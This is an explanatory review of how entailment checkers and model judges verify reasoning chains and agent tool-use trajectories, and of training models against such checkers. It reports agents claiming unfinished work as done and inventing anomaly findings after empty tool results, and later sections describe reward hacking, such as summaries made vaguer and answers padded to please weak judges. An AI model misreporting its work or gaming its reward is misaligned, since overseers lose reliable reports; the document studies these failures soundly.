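Writers leave out facts they expect readers to know. In an example from Ling and colleagues, a person eats four apples a day, and the question is how many they will eat in November. The answer, 120, depends on November having 30 days, which the question doesn't mention. A strict checker rejects the step that uses this fact, while a lenient one fills in the fact but might fill in a false one elsewhere.

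Such gaps are common in human writing. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) translated samples of human-written explanations from three datasets into formal logic. About 58% were not logically valid, including 26% that lacked only a plausible premise.

One explanation of why changes in the environment don't affect a bean plant's seed type relies on two premises, that seed type is inherited and that the environment affects acquired traits. The conclusion follows only if the environment affects only acquired traits, and if a trait affected by a change in the environment counts as affected by the environment. Few readers would notice that either assumption is missing.

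Arithmetic causes a different problem. The equation 900 × 20 = 18,000 is true whatever the source contains, so in strict logic every source entails it. The checker has to do the calculation, because comparing the equation with the source can't show whether it is correct. A calculator can do this reliably, but a person or program must first pick out the right numbers, units and operation. In REVEAL, problems with calculations or units affected 42% of the logical steps on which annotators disagreed most.

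Reasoning also uses temporary assumptions. For example, a model might write, "Suppose the library replaced all 1,200 books. That would cost 24,000 euros, which is over budget, so it can't replace them all." The argument is sound, but a plain checker rejects its first sentence because nothing in the question supports it. Adding the assumption to the source fixes that, but later steps could then rely on it after the model has dropped it, so the checker needs to track where each assumption begins and ends.

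Abandoned attempts cause a similar problem. A model might write that 4,000 euros will be left, then correct the answer to 2,000 because it should have replaced 900 books. A checker that keeps the highest entailment score could pass either figure, since both appear in earlier steps. If the lowest step score decides the verdict, the checker rejects the chain for a mistake the model has already fixed.

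### Checking each step against its own premises

Ling and colleagues had ChatGPT number the facts in a question and cite the premises of each reasoning step by number. ChatGPT then judged each step given only the premises cited for it. They tested this on six tasks, including school math and working out dates, with 50 valid and 50 flawed reasoning chains for each task.

| What ChatGPT read | Valid chains accepted | Flawed chains rejected | Average |
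|---|---|---|---|
| The whole chain at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step with all earlier statements | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step with its cited premises | 85% | 54% | 69% |

Guessing would average 50%. The first row is less comparable because those chains didn't use the numbered format. Removing irrelevant statements helped, but so did including a worked example in the prompt. Without the example, the last method averaged only 53%. The method also failed (51%) on joining the last letters of several words, a task where each step depends on all the steps before it.

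When a step is checked only against the premises it cites, a correct calculation can fail because a citation is missing. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. ChatGPT correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the difference, not the March figure, so the check rejected the step. The rejection is reasonable as a judgment of the written argument, but it is a false alarm for someone who only wants the right answer.

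The method also missed a misreading of the question. In the problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and her parents give her more pennies. ChatGPT was asked how many pennies she has, but it converted the quarters into 250 pennies, and its later steps followed from this reading.

In Mukherjee and colleagues' method, a second model reads a finished chain and lists the premises of each step, so the original model doesn't have to cite anything. A model then checks each step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against those premises. The larger models they tested found roughly 90% or more of the premises in math solutions.

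The table shows how often two models labeled steps correctly in school math solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

| Model and context | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, listed premises | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, listed premises | 94% | 55% | 45% |

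The large gains in the last column come mainly from a rule rather than from better judgment by the model. When premises are listed, a program labels any valid step that has a wrong premise as an accumulation error, so the model no longer has to recognize these errors itself. If the model misses the false step 2 in the library example, the program won't mark steps 3 and 4 either. A false alarm at step 1 would make the program wrongly mark every step that depends on it, which may partly explain why accuracy on correct steps fell.

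Errors that researchers plant are easier to find than natural ones. When GPT-4o could see all earlier steps, it labeled 75% of steps correctly in school math solutions with planted errors but only 54% in those with natural errors. Benchmarks built from planted errors can therefore make a checker look better than it is.

If a checker is given only a short list of premises for each step, it can't detect a contradiction between a step that follows from those premises and an earlier step that isn't on the list.

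### Translating steps into logic

A logic solver can compare a step with everything established so far without irrelevant statements affecting the result. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each step into a formula, which the solver Z3 tests against the earlier formulas. The step follows from them if its formula must be true whenever they are all true, and contradicts them if its formula must then be false.

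Often neither holds, because the step relies on something unstated. The language model then proposes premises from the supplied text or from common sense, and the solver checks the step again. For example, the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" doesn't follow from his birth in 2005 until the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

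The table shows the results for chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column follows from the published figures.

| Task | Chains that passed | Right answers, all chains | Right answers, passed | Right answers, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45% | 76% | 94% | 61% |
| Tax law | 15% | 80% | 87% | 79% |
| Biomedical questions | 25% | 81% | 84% | 80% |

Passing the check helped predict a correct answer on the logic puzzles, where the questions come with explicit rules. It barely did so on the biomedical questions, where 84% of the passed chains and 80% of the rejected ones reached the right answer. These figures don't show how many flawed steps the method caught, because Feng and colleagues compared its verdicts with final answers and had no labels for the steps.

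Without the added premises, at most 3.3% of chains passed on any task. Strict logic therefore rejects nearly all ordinary reasoning, as Valentino and colleagues' study of human explanations would suggest. But a model allowed to add premises may invent whatever makes the step valid. Feng and colleagues had a prompted judge review the added premises, and it found 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones acceptable.

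Translation can fail even when the solver works correctly. For example, Feng and colleagues write that the false step "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict the rule about Charlie's age. However, the rule sets only an upper limit of 18, so an age of 14 would satisfy both. The solver would classify the step as unproven, not contradictory, because the formula includes only half of what people know about ages and birth years.

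Some sentences have no good translation. Ling and colleagues say moral reasoning and words such as "likely" are hard to express in program code, and they are awkward in this kind of logic too. VeriCoT labels a step "untranslatable" after several failed attempts.

The published procedure also has no way to make a temporary assumption and later withdraw it, so a proof that begins by supposing something false could fail at its first step. Even when a chain passes, Feng and colleagues claim only that the formulas follow from the added premises. Those premises and the original sentences could still be wrong.

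### Long traces from reasoning models

Reasoning models often write dozens or hundreds of steps. Even if each of 50 steps independently has a 98% chance of being valid, the chance that all of them are valid is only 36%. But the answer may depend on only some of the steps. If tracing the premises shows that it depends on 15, the chance that those 15 are all valid is 74%.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan et al., 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system that combines premise tracing with a fact checker and a solver. ReasonDiag splits a trace into sentences and sets aside those with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach". It links the rest to their premises, searches the web for evidence on factual claims and translates the logical steps for the Z3 solver.

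The test used 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences labeled by people. All three methods in the table ran on GPT-5. Precision and recall here measure error detection.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 31% | 80% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 with a yes-or-no prompt for each sentence | 43% | 66% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 with a prompt designed for longer sections | 5% | 4% | 0.04 |

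ReasonDiag found the most errors, but about seven in ten of its flags were false alarms. Chen and colleagues accept this because a person reviews the flags, and missing an error could be worse for that person than checking a sound step. Some of the false alarms come from the system's design, because the solver rejects a step for any small leap or unstated assumption, and the system also flags a factual claim when its search finds conflicting evidence or none.

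The figures are uncertain because they come from only 13 traces. Still, the difference between the two GPT-5 prompts suggests that a poor result may reflect the prompt more than the model. The annotators also counted errors that the model later corrected, so some of the errors included in recall did not harm the answer.

ReasonDiag draws the links between steps so that users can see which errors reached the answer. One participant used it on a question about a baseball player's 1977 statistics. Early in the trace, the model gave figures with remarks such as "I'm not sure", but it later repeated them as facts without new evidence. A checker that accepts earlier steps as the source could pass the later, more confident version, particularly if it ignores the earlier doubt.

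The same trace listed facts about another player, Roy White, then stopped discussing him without making the comparison the question required. Checking each sentence would miss this omission.

Newer models also make mistakes when they judge steps directly from a prompt. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four small or inexpensive models on 600 items from PRMBench, a benchmark of flawed solutions. The last three columns show how often each model identified the first error, by type of flaw.

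| Model | Steps judged correctly | Invalid step | Missing condition or similar trap | Redundant step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81% | 77% | 59% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70% | 75% | 50% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 71% | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 79% | 71% | 48% | 72% |

All four models were much better at finding an invalid step than at noticing a missing condition or similar trap. Giving them the correct final answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, so knowing that an answer is wrong may do little to help a model locate the mistake. The test didn't include the leading models of late 2026, which would probably score higher.

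All these methods need written steps. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), better pretraining and some architecture changes make models better at reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less text to check. If a model answers the library question with only "4,000 euros", a checker can still redo the calculation and reject the answer, but it can't trace the mistake to the number of books because the model never wrote that step.

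## Can they check what an agent says and does with its tools?

Entailment checkers can catch an agent that misreports what its tools returned. But an agent can run the wrong command, skip a required step or do work assigned to another agent, all without making a false statement.

Suppose an agent orders books for a library. It looks up the book budget, and the tool returns a balance of 20,000 euros. The agent spends 18,000 euros on books, then tells the librarian that 20,000 euros are left. The tool result supports this claim, but the purchase has made that result out of date.

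### A source that keeps changing

In a trajectory, the source grows with every tool result. If the library's agent had looked up the balance again after ordering, the source would contain both 20,000 and 2,000 euros, and the checker could use the later figure. But the agent didn't, so the checker has to distinguish actions that change the balance, such as placing an order, from those that don't, such as searching a catalog. Even that isn't enough if a colleague spends money from the same budget, because the trajectory won't show it.

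Tool results also come in forms that most NLI training data lacks, such as tables, program code and error messages. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors trained on ordinary documents handle these forms. They built 48,741 examples from conversations in which a model calls a tool and then answers the user. In many examples, they altered the tool result or the answer so that the two no longer matched. The detectors had to mark the wrong words in each answer, which is a different task from scoring entailment but uses the same inputs. The table shows their F1 for three kinds of error, counting only answers where the detector identified the right kind.

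| Detector | Training data | Contradicted values | Unsupported additions | Nonexistent tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | RAGTruth documents | 10.7 | 55.2 | 66.8 |
| ModernBERT-large | Tool conversations | 59.3 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | RAGTruth documents | 22.1 | 54.8 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Tool conversations | 71.8 | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| Kimi 2.6 | None, prompted only | 56.1 | 73.8 | 73.6 |

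The detectors trained on documents did worst when the answer contradicted a value in the tool result, which seems the simplest case for an entailment check. Training on tool conversations helped a lot, but the same methods produced the training and test errors, so some of the gain may come from recognizing signs of how the errors were made. The team found one such sign in the examples with a nonexistent tool, where 99% of the answers ended with an offer beginning "Would you like", and rewrote these endings before the final tests.

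Contradictions were also the rarest kind of error when Ivanov and colleagues had four fairly small models write answers and planted no mistakes in them. Language models judged 2,155 of these answers to be wrong. About 33% of the wrong answers left out something the user had asked for, 30% added unsupported material, 23% mentioned an action that no available tool could perform, and 14% contradicted the tool result.

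### An empty result and a confident answer

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from building maintenance. A user asks a team of AI agents whether the condenser water flow of Chiller 6, a cooling machine, had any anomalies during one week in 2020.

| Step | Action | Tool result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Download the chiller's sensor history | A file |
| 2 | List the file's contents | The list includes condenser water flow |
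| 3 | Run the anomaly detection tool on that sensor | Nothing |
| 4 | Answer the user | None. The answer is that there were anomalies |

A checker that compares the answer with the tool results should reject the claim. The results show that the sensor data exist but not whether there were any anomalies, so the claim is neutral. A claim that there were no anomalies would also be neutral, so the checker should reject it too.

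When a tool returns nothing, the correct answer is that it returned nothing and the question remains open. A checker can confirm this only if its source records that the tool ran and produced no output. If a program joins all the tool results into one text, the empty result disappears, and the checker may reject the honest answer along with the invented ones. Some tools return an empty list when they have searched and found no anomalies, so the checker also needs the tool's documentation to tell a failed run from a negative finding.

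A checker can also be misled if its source includes the agent's own words. Just before answering, the summarizing agent wrote that it would summarize the anomaly findings. No findings existed, but a checker that treats the agent's sentence as evidence could give the false answer a higher score. A rule like the one in *AgentLTL* (2026), which requires every entity in the final answer to appear in earlier tool results, could also miss the error because the chiller and its sensor are real.

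Such overstatement is common on these tasks, which come from the benchmark described in *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The paper's automated analysis of 881 trajectories found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed.

A tool can also return a result that the agent shouldn't use. One of the benchmark's tasks asks for a forecast of Chiller 9's energy use, but the chiller was off and its power readings were all zero. The expected answer is that the data are insufficient. If an agent ran the forecasting tool anyway and correctly reported its output, an entailment check would pass the claim.

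### Five kinds of error in 225 trajectories

The chiller example comes from Trajel, a dataset by Badave and colleagues that contains 225 trajectories from six model configurations working on 42 maintenance tasks. Both a language model and a human reviewer judged each trajectory. The human reviewer typically spent 8 to 12 minutes on each one.

Badave and colleagues count a thought or action as a hallucination if it fails any of three tests:

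- It must be consistent with the earlier tool results.
- It must be consistent with the task's goals and rules.
- It must stay within the agent's assigned role.

Only the first test resembles an ordinary entailment check. The dataset sorts the errors into five types, and one trajectory can contain several. The table shows how many trajectories the human reviewers marked with each type and how many of those the judge also marked with that type.

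| Type | What goes wrong | Marked by people | Also marked by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | The agent skips, reorders or invents a required step | 95 | 78 |
| Factual | It contradicts the true data | 65 | 50 |
| Scope | It acts or makes claims outside its role | 49 | 33 |
| Logical | Its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises | 21 | 4 |
| Referential | It refers to an earlier result or object that isn't in the trajectory | 17 | 3 |

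The reviewers marked the chiller answer as both a procedural error, because it claimed that an analysis had been completed, and a factual error, because it reported anomalies that no tool had detected. Across the dataset, they found more errors in agents' actions (70) than in their responses (58) or thoughts (40). A checker that reads only the final answer would therefore miss many of these errors.

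The judge did worst on logical and referential errors, even though these types fit entailment most naturally. A reference to a missing result has no support in the trajectory, and a faulty conclusion doesn't follow from the steps before it. Part of the problem may be the prompt, which defined some types differently from the dataset. It described a referential error as mentioning something that doesn't exist. That wouldn't cover a real sensor that the agent never looked up. The numbers are also small, with only 38 marks for the two types combined.

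### How far to trust the Trajel results

Badave and colleagues compared the judge with three trained detectors. One was an NLI model that used the trajectory so far as the source and the next thought and action as the claim. BERT processed one step at a time, and Longformer, a model for long texts, processed the whole trajectory.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
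| Flagging every trajectory | 68.3% | 100% | 0.812 | 0.500 |
| Prompted judge | 79.7% | 92.2% | 0.855 | – |
| BERT | 54.8% | 63.9% | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| NLI model | 50.0% | 64.3% | 0.563 | 0.689 |
| Longformer | 47.1% | 61.5% | 0.533 | 0.599 |

The NLI model had the best AUROC of the three trained detectors, but flagging every trajectory would have given a much higher F1. However, these rows can't all describe the same trajectories. People found errors in 153 trajectories and none in 71 (one label was incomplete). At 64.3% recall, the NLI model would have caught about 98 of the 153. At 50% precision, it would also have raised about 98 false alarms, but only 71 trajectories were correct.

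Badave and colleagues must therefore have tested the trained detectors on another set, which they don't describe. The NLI model's figures would fit a set with as few as 14 errors, if it caught nine of them and raised nine false alarms. Its F1 isn't comparable with the 0.812, and an AUROC from so few examples would be very uncertain. The result is also weak evidence of how well a better-trained NLI model could do, because there were at most 225 trajectories for training and testing.

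The format may also have hurt the NLI model's results. The model checked only thoughts and actions, but the published chiller record puts the final answer in the field for tool results. If the team gave the model records in that format, it never checked the false sentence in that answer.

The judge's balanced accuracy was about 71%, compared with 50% for flagging every trajectory. Its F1 of 0.855 was only slightly higher than flagging everything would score, but F1 doesn't count the correct trajectories a judge passes. This judge passed 35 of the 71 correct trajectories and wrongly flagged the other 36.

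The study also favored the judge in other ways. The judge's prompt included the expected answer, which nobody has when an agent does new work. Badave and colleagues describe the human review as blind, but each reviewer's file contained the judge's verdict, with instructions to ignore it at first. Even so, agreement between the judge and the reviewers was only moderate (kappa 0.456). That figure reflects the judge's mistakes as well as any unclear cases, so it doesn't measure how often two people would agree.

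The strongest predictors in the study were simple quality flags that the benchmark assigns at the end of a run. People found errors in 9.1% of trajectories with the flag for clear and justified reasoning and in 94.3% of those without it. This flag alone had an AUROC of 0.908. The flag for task completion predicted errors almost as well, with people finding them in 2.3% of trajectories that had the flag and 90.0% of those that didn't.

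Badave and colleagues suggest using such flags to monitor agents as they work, but the flags may largely duplicate the labels. If an agent claims success without finishing, a reviewer who sees this will mark a procedural error, and the trajectory will also fail the completion check. Patel and colleagues' scores for completion, data retrieval and verification also come from a language model that reads the whole trajectory and a description of the expected answer. A monitor that has to stop a harmful action doesn't have the expected answer or the rest of the trajectory.

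### Finding the step where an error began

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests two separate tasks, detecting an error and locating its origin. The benchmark has 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, averaging 7.6 steps each. A trajectory counts as wrong if its final answer differs from the reference answer, which happens in 443 of them. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer.

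In one trajectory, the agent misdefines three regions in its first step and passes the wrong definitions to a Python program. The program's output may fully support the final answer, so an entailment check could accept that answer. The checker can catch the mistake only by comparing the first step with the question.

AgentHallu labels answers by whether they are correct, not whether the agent's sources support them. An agent that accurately reports an error from a web page counts as wrong, and one that guesses the right answer counts as correct. The results therefore measure how well models work as general judges more than how well they check entailment. The table gives macro F1 for detection, followed by the percentage of wrong trajectories in which each model identified the responsible step.

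| Model | Detection | Location, all errors | Location, reasoning errors | Location, tool-use errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 32.7 | 57.6 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6 | 41.1 | 64.4 | 14.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.6 | 33.4 | 44.9 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 52.1 | 19.0 | 27.1 | 7.8 |
| Random guessing | 48.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 7.2 |

GPT-5 was the best at detecting wrong trajectories but did worse than random guessing at locating tool-use errors, which include wrong arguments, unnecessary calls and missing calls. A missing call is especially hard to locate because the agent did nothing at the point where it should have acted.

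GPT-5 located fewer of the responsible steps in longer trajectories, finding 40.3% in trajectories of up to five steps but 23.9% in those with 11 or more. Showing it the trajectory one step at a time and stopping at the first error raised its overall location score from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens and slightly lowered its detection score.

These models would do better on ordinary trajectories than their low scores suggest. Liu, Yang and colleagues removed every trajectory on which four models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, gave the same verdict and step, which left the cases where such models disagree. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

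Even people found the task hard. Although the annotators had the reference answer and worked solutions drafted by language models, they initially agreed on 98.9% of the verdicts but only 77.9% of the responsible steps.

### Controlled errors in real trajectories

HaluCheck, a 2026 benchmark by Qiu, Liu and colleagues (*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*), avoids some of this uncertainty by planting the errors. Its agent section, HaluAgent, starts with real trajectories in English and Chinese. A language model changes one turn to introduce a planning, tool-use or perception error, then adjusts the later turns so the trajectory stays coherent. In a perception error, for example, a database returns the ID 5 for an author and the agent reports 8. In a planning error, the agent starts from an unsupported assumption.

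The test set contains equal numbers of altered and original trajectories, so guessing would score 50%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.4, judged 72.4% of trajectories correctly in English. In Chinese, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 64.6%, and the other 13 models scored between 45.6% and 54.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 50.0%, as it would if it gave every trajectory the same verdict.

Bad labels can't explain scores this low. People who inspected a sample judged 84% of the Chinese alterations and 92% of the English ones valid. If the other 16% of the Chinese alterations left the trajectory correct and all other labels were right, a perfect checker would still score about 92%.

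On average, the models missed 16% of the perception errors and 27% of the planning errors. This fits the idea that a misread tool result is easier to check because the correct value is in the source. But a model that flags too many trajectories also misses few errors, so these figures alone don't show that the models can check perception well.

HaluCheck also measures how often a model finds the first wrong turn, but only among altered trajectories that the model has already flagged. AgentHallu counts every wrong trajectory. A model that flags 70% of the wrong trajectories and finds the first wrong turn in 60% of those would score 60% on HaluCheck's measure and 42% on AgentHallu's. HaluCheck's measure can therefore be misleading by itself. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest location score in Chinese, 68.1%, although its detection accuracy was only 46.1%.

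Success on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. Across the 14 models, accuracy on HaluAgent's English trajectories had almost no linear correlation (0.17) with accuracy on AgentHallu. The share of wrong trajectories that a model caught was strongly correlated between the two (0.87), perhaps because some models flag errors more readily. Two small models that Qiu and colleagues trained on HaluCheck's data improved on HaluCheck's own tests but got worse on agent trajectories from other sources.

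### Turning an action into claims

A checker can't test a command such as "Refund order 417" directly, but it can test claims about whether the action is justified:

- The customer asked for a refund of order 417.
- Order 417 belongs to this customer.
- The store's policy allows a refund for this order.
- Nobody has refunded it already.

The conversation can support the first claim, and a tool result can support the second. The third also needs the store's policy, and the fourth needs an up-to-date order record. If the agent later says that the refund went through, the checker also needs the payment tool's response. An entailment checker can check some actions this way, but someone must first decide which claims each kind of action depends on.

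Checking whether earlier results support an action works better for consequential actions than for exploratory ones. An agent may search a folder because it doesn't know what the folder contains, so no earlier result will support the guess that the right file is there. Requiring such support would stop the agent from investigating.

The table shows what a checker needs for different agent errors.

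| Error | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Misread result | The tool returns 32 °C and the agent reports 52 °C | The tool result |
| Invented result | The agent reports anomalies after an empty result | All tool results, including empty ones |
| Faulty conclusion | The agent says a sensor is broken because its latest reading is high | The results the conclusion relies on |
| Invented ability | The agent offers to book a repair but has no booking tool | The list of available tools |
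| Skipped step | The agent orders a part without the required inspection | The task rules and the full record of actions |
| Action outside the agent's role | A forecasting agent creates a repair order | The permitted roles |
| Outdated report | The agent reports the balance from before its order | The current state of the environment |
| Wrong target | The agent refunds a different purchase | The user's request and the current order record |

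Ordinary entailment can express the first three errors if the source is complete and readable by the checker. Checking for an invented ability only requires adding the tool list to the source. For the other errors, a prompted judge could read the rules, roles and current records as additional sources. It would then have to combine a rule with several entries in the record, and sometimes establish from the whole record that a required action never happened. These inferences are harder than matching a claim to one tool result.

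*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that reads the rules, the tool list and the history before an agent acts. It tests whether the proposed action relies on unsupported information, breaks a rule or uses the wrong tool. If the action fails the check, the agent receives the reasons and revises it. When creating training labels, the system could also consult the correct sequence of actions, because the information available at a given step often isn't enough to tell whether an action is right.

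In tests on retail, airline, telecom and telehealth tasks, Saeidi and colleagues ran two small agents with and without the checker. The checker raised the success rate on single attempts in five of eight comparisons. But the share of tasks an agent completed in all four attempts rose in only two comparisons and fell in five. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the telecom and telehealth tests had only 18 and 20 tasks. Still, the results suggest that access to the rules and tools doesn't by itself make a checker reliable, because false alarms can lead an agent to abandon a correct action.

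## What happens when a model is trained or selected by such a checker?

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate answers, and a checker keeps 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. If 10% of the candidates are correct, the checker keeps 90 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the answers it keeps are wrong. If only 1% are correct, it keeps 9 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, so about 85% of the answers it keeps are wrong.

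The checker's error rates are the same in both cases, but fewer answers are correct on the harder task, so a larger share of the answers that pass are wrong. Generating more candidates doesn't change that share. If a model can't answer a question at all and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 wrong attempts passes is over 99%.

Harder tasks can also raise the checker's error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checks used in training. In one, by Zhou and colleagues, a checker without access to the right answer rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49% to the hardest quarter. At the 49% rate, about 91% of the passes in the 1% example would be wrong. The checker also rejected only 17% of wrong answers written by a stronger model, compared with 68% of those written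 by a weaker one.

Training, unlike selection, changes the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes outputs, receives a score for each (the reward), and becomes more likely to write whatever scored well. If the wrong answers that pass share a feature the model can reproduce, it will write more of them and the 5% error rate will grow, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

### An NLI model as the reward for summaries

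Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used the T5 checker from *TRUE* as the reward for training a model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. A penalty kept the model close to its original behavior. They also trained a summarizer on only the 60% of training summaries that the checker accepted. People rated 100 summaries from each version.

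| Summarizer | Passed by the checker | Supported, by people | Length in tokens | Tokens also in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 | 68.9% |
| Trained on filtered summaries | 74.5% | 31.3% | 20.7 | 69.2% |
| Rewarded, strong penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 | 72.1% |
| Rewarded, weak penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 | 75.0% |

Filtering raised the checker's pass rate by almost 11 points, but the 4-point rise in human ratings is within the margin of error. The reward worked much better. With the weak penalty, it raised the pass rate by 31 points and human ratings by 29, so most of the gain was real.

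However, training made the checker much less useful for finding the remaining errors. It rejected 36% of the original summaries, but people found fault with 73%, so it could have caught at most half of the faulty ones. It rejected 5% of the trained model's summaries, but people found fault with 43%, so it could have caught at most an eighth. The raters were strict because they were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation. But most of the remaining errors were names, numbers, places or roles missing from the article, and the checker had passed most of the summaries with those errors.

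The summaries became 18% shorter and shared more words with the article, though the model still copied few long passages. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training. In 27 the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest, and in 13 it had become vaguer, for example by saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Even so, readers judged that 78% of the summaries from the weak-penalty version covered the important points, up from 62%. But the smallest summarizer, with 220 million parameters, learned to write only half as much as the reference summaries.

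*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* combines two weak checks to select training pairs of similarly worded summaries. It keeps a pair only if convolutional SummaC and a text-similarity measure score the same summary higher. The paper reports gains across old and new models. Requiring agreement removes mistakes that only one check makes, but both probably give higher scores to wording close to the article.

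### Rewarding supported claims

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to longer texts in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had small Llama models write several biographies of each person and several answers to each medical question, scored each text with FActScore, and trained the models to prefer the higher-scoring text in each pair.

For Llama 2, the average biography went from 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect facts to 17.1 correct and 2.0 incorrect, so the model didn't raise its score just by writing less. For the older Llama 1, human raters' accuracy rating for biographies rose by 26 points, about as much as the FActScore. For medical answers, the human rating rose by 18 points and the FActScore by 27, so about a third of the FActScore gain did not appear in the human ratings. Some biographies also presented accurate facts out of chronological order,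 which FActScore can't detect.

The model in that experiment learned from a fixed set of texts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) instead scored new answers throughout training, which gives a model more opportunity to learn what scores well with the checker. When they rewarded only the share of supported claims, the answers became shorter and less detailed, because an answer with one supported claim scores as well as an answer with fifty claims that are all supported. When they also rewarded the number of supported claims, the model could add correct facts that didn't help answer the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

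Their final reward for an answer with F supported claims out of T is

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB.

B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. An answer with all 5 claims supported scores 0.83 on the first term, and one with 20 of 25 supported scores 0.77. The second term favors the longer answer, and the third discourages irrelevant facts. On six sets of questions, training with this reward raised the average share of supported claims by 23.1 percentage points and their number by 23%. But Chen and colleagues used a faster version of VeriScore for training and the original VeriScore for testing, so the test probably makes many of the same mistakes as the reward.

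Another drawback of ranking whole answers is that the preferred answer may still contain false sentences. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore trains a model only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect ones of the rejected answer.

### Weak and strong judges

Most of the verifiers in the 2026 studies are prompted judges or programs that test a specific property, so their error rates don't apply to NLI models. The mechanisms in these studies can still apply if an entailment checker makes the same kind of mistake and the model being trained can exploit it.

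*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with a rubric, or list of criteria for a good answer. A judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, which is largely an entailment check with the answer as the source and the criterion as the claim.

One study compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models formed a reference panel that was not used in training. On medical answers from the untrained model, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of criteria and the strong judge on 8%.

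Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used for training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores leveled off. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 with the weak judge and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the end of training.

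Both judges failed in similar ways. In 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35% the judge treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a broad match in topic. Entailment checkers make similar mistakes, such as accepting a composite claim on evidence for one part, so they are likely to produce the same kind of results, though not necessarily to the same degree.

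Even training with the strong judge didn't guarantee better answers. The panel preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults, so a perfect entailment check of the criteria would not have fixed the problem.

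### Padding the evidence

The panel in that study was made up of models, so some of its verdicts could be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task that a program can score exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model explains each decision by naming the features behind it. The features can be combined in only 124,416 ways, so the program can work out exactly which ones matter.

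The true score rewards naming the features that matter and leaving out the others. The model scored 0.731 before training. The researchers trained it with the true score and with several flawed versions, some of them twice.

| Reward used for training | True score afterwards | Reward at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 | 0.932, 0.887 |
| Rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 0.619, 0.458 |
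| Language model identifies the named features | 0.865 | 1.000 |
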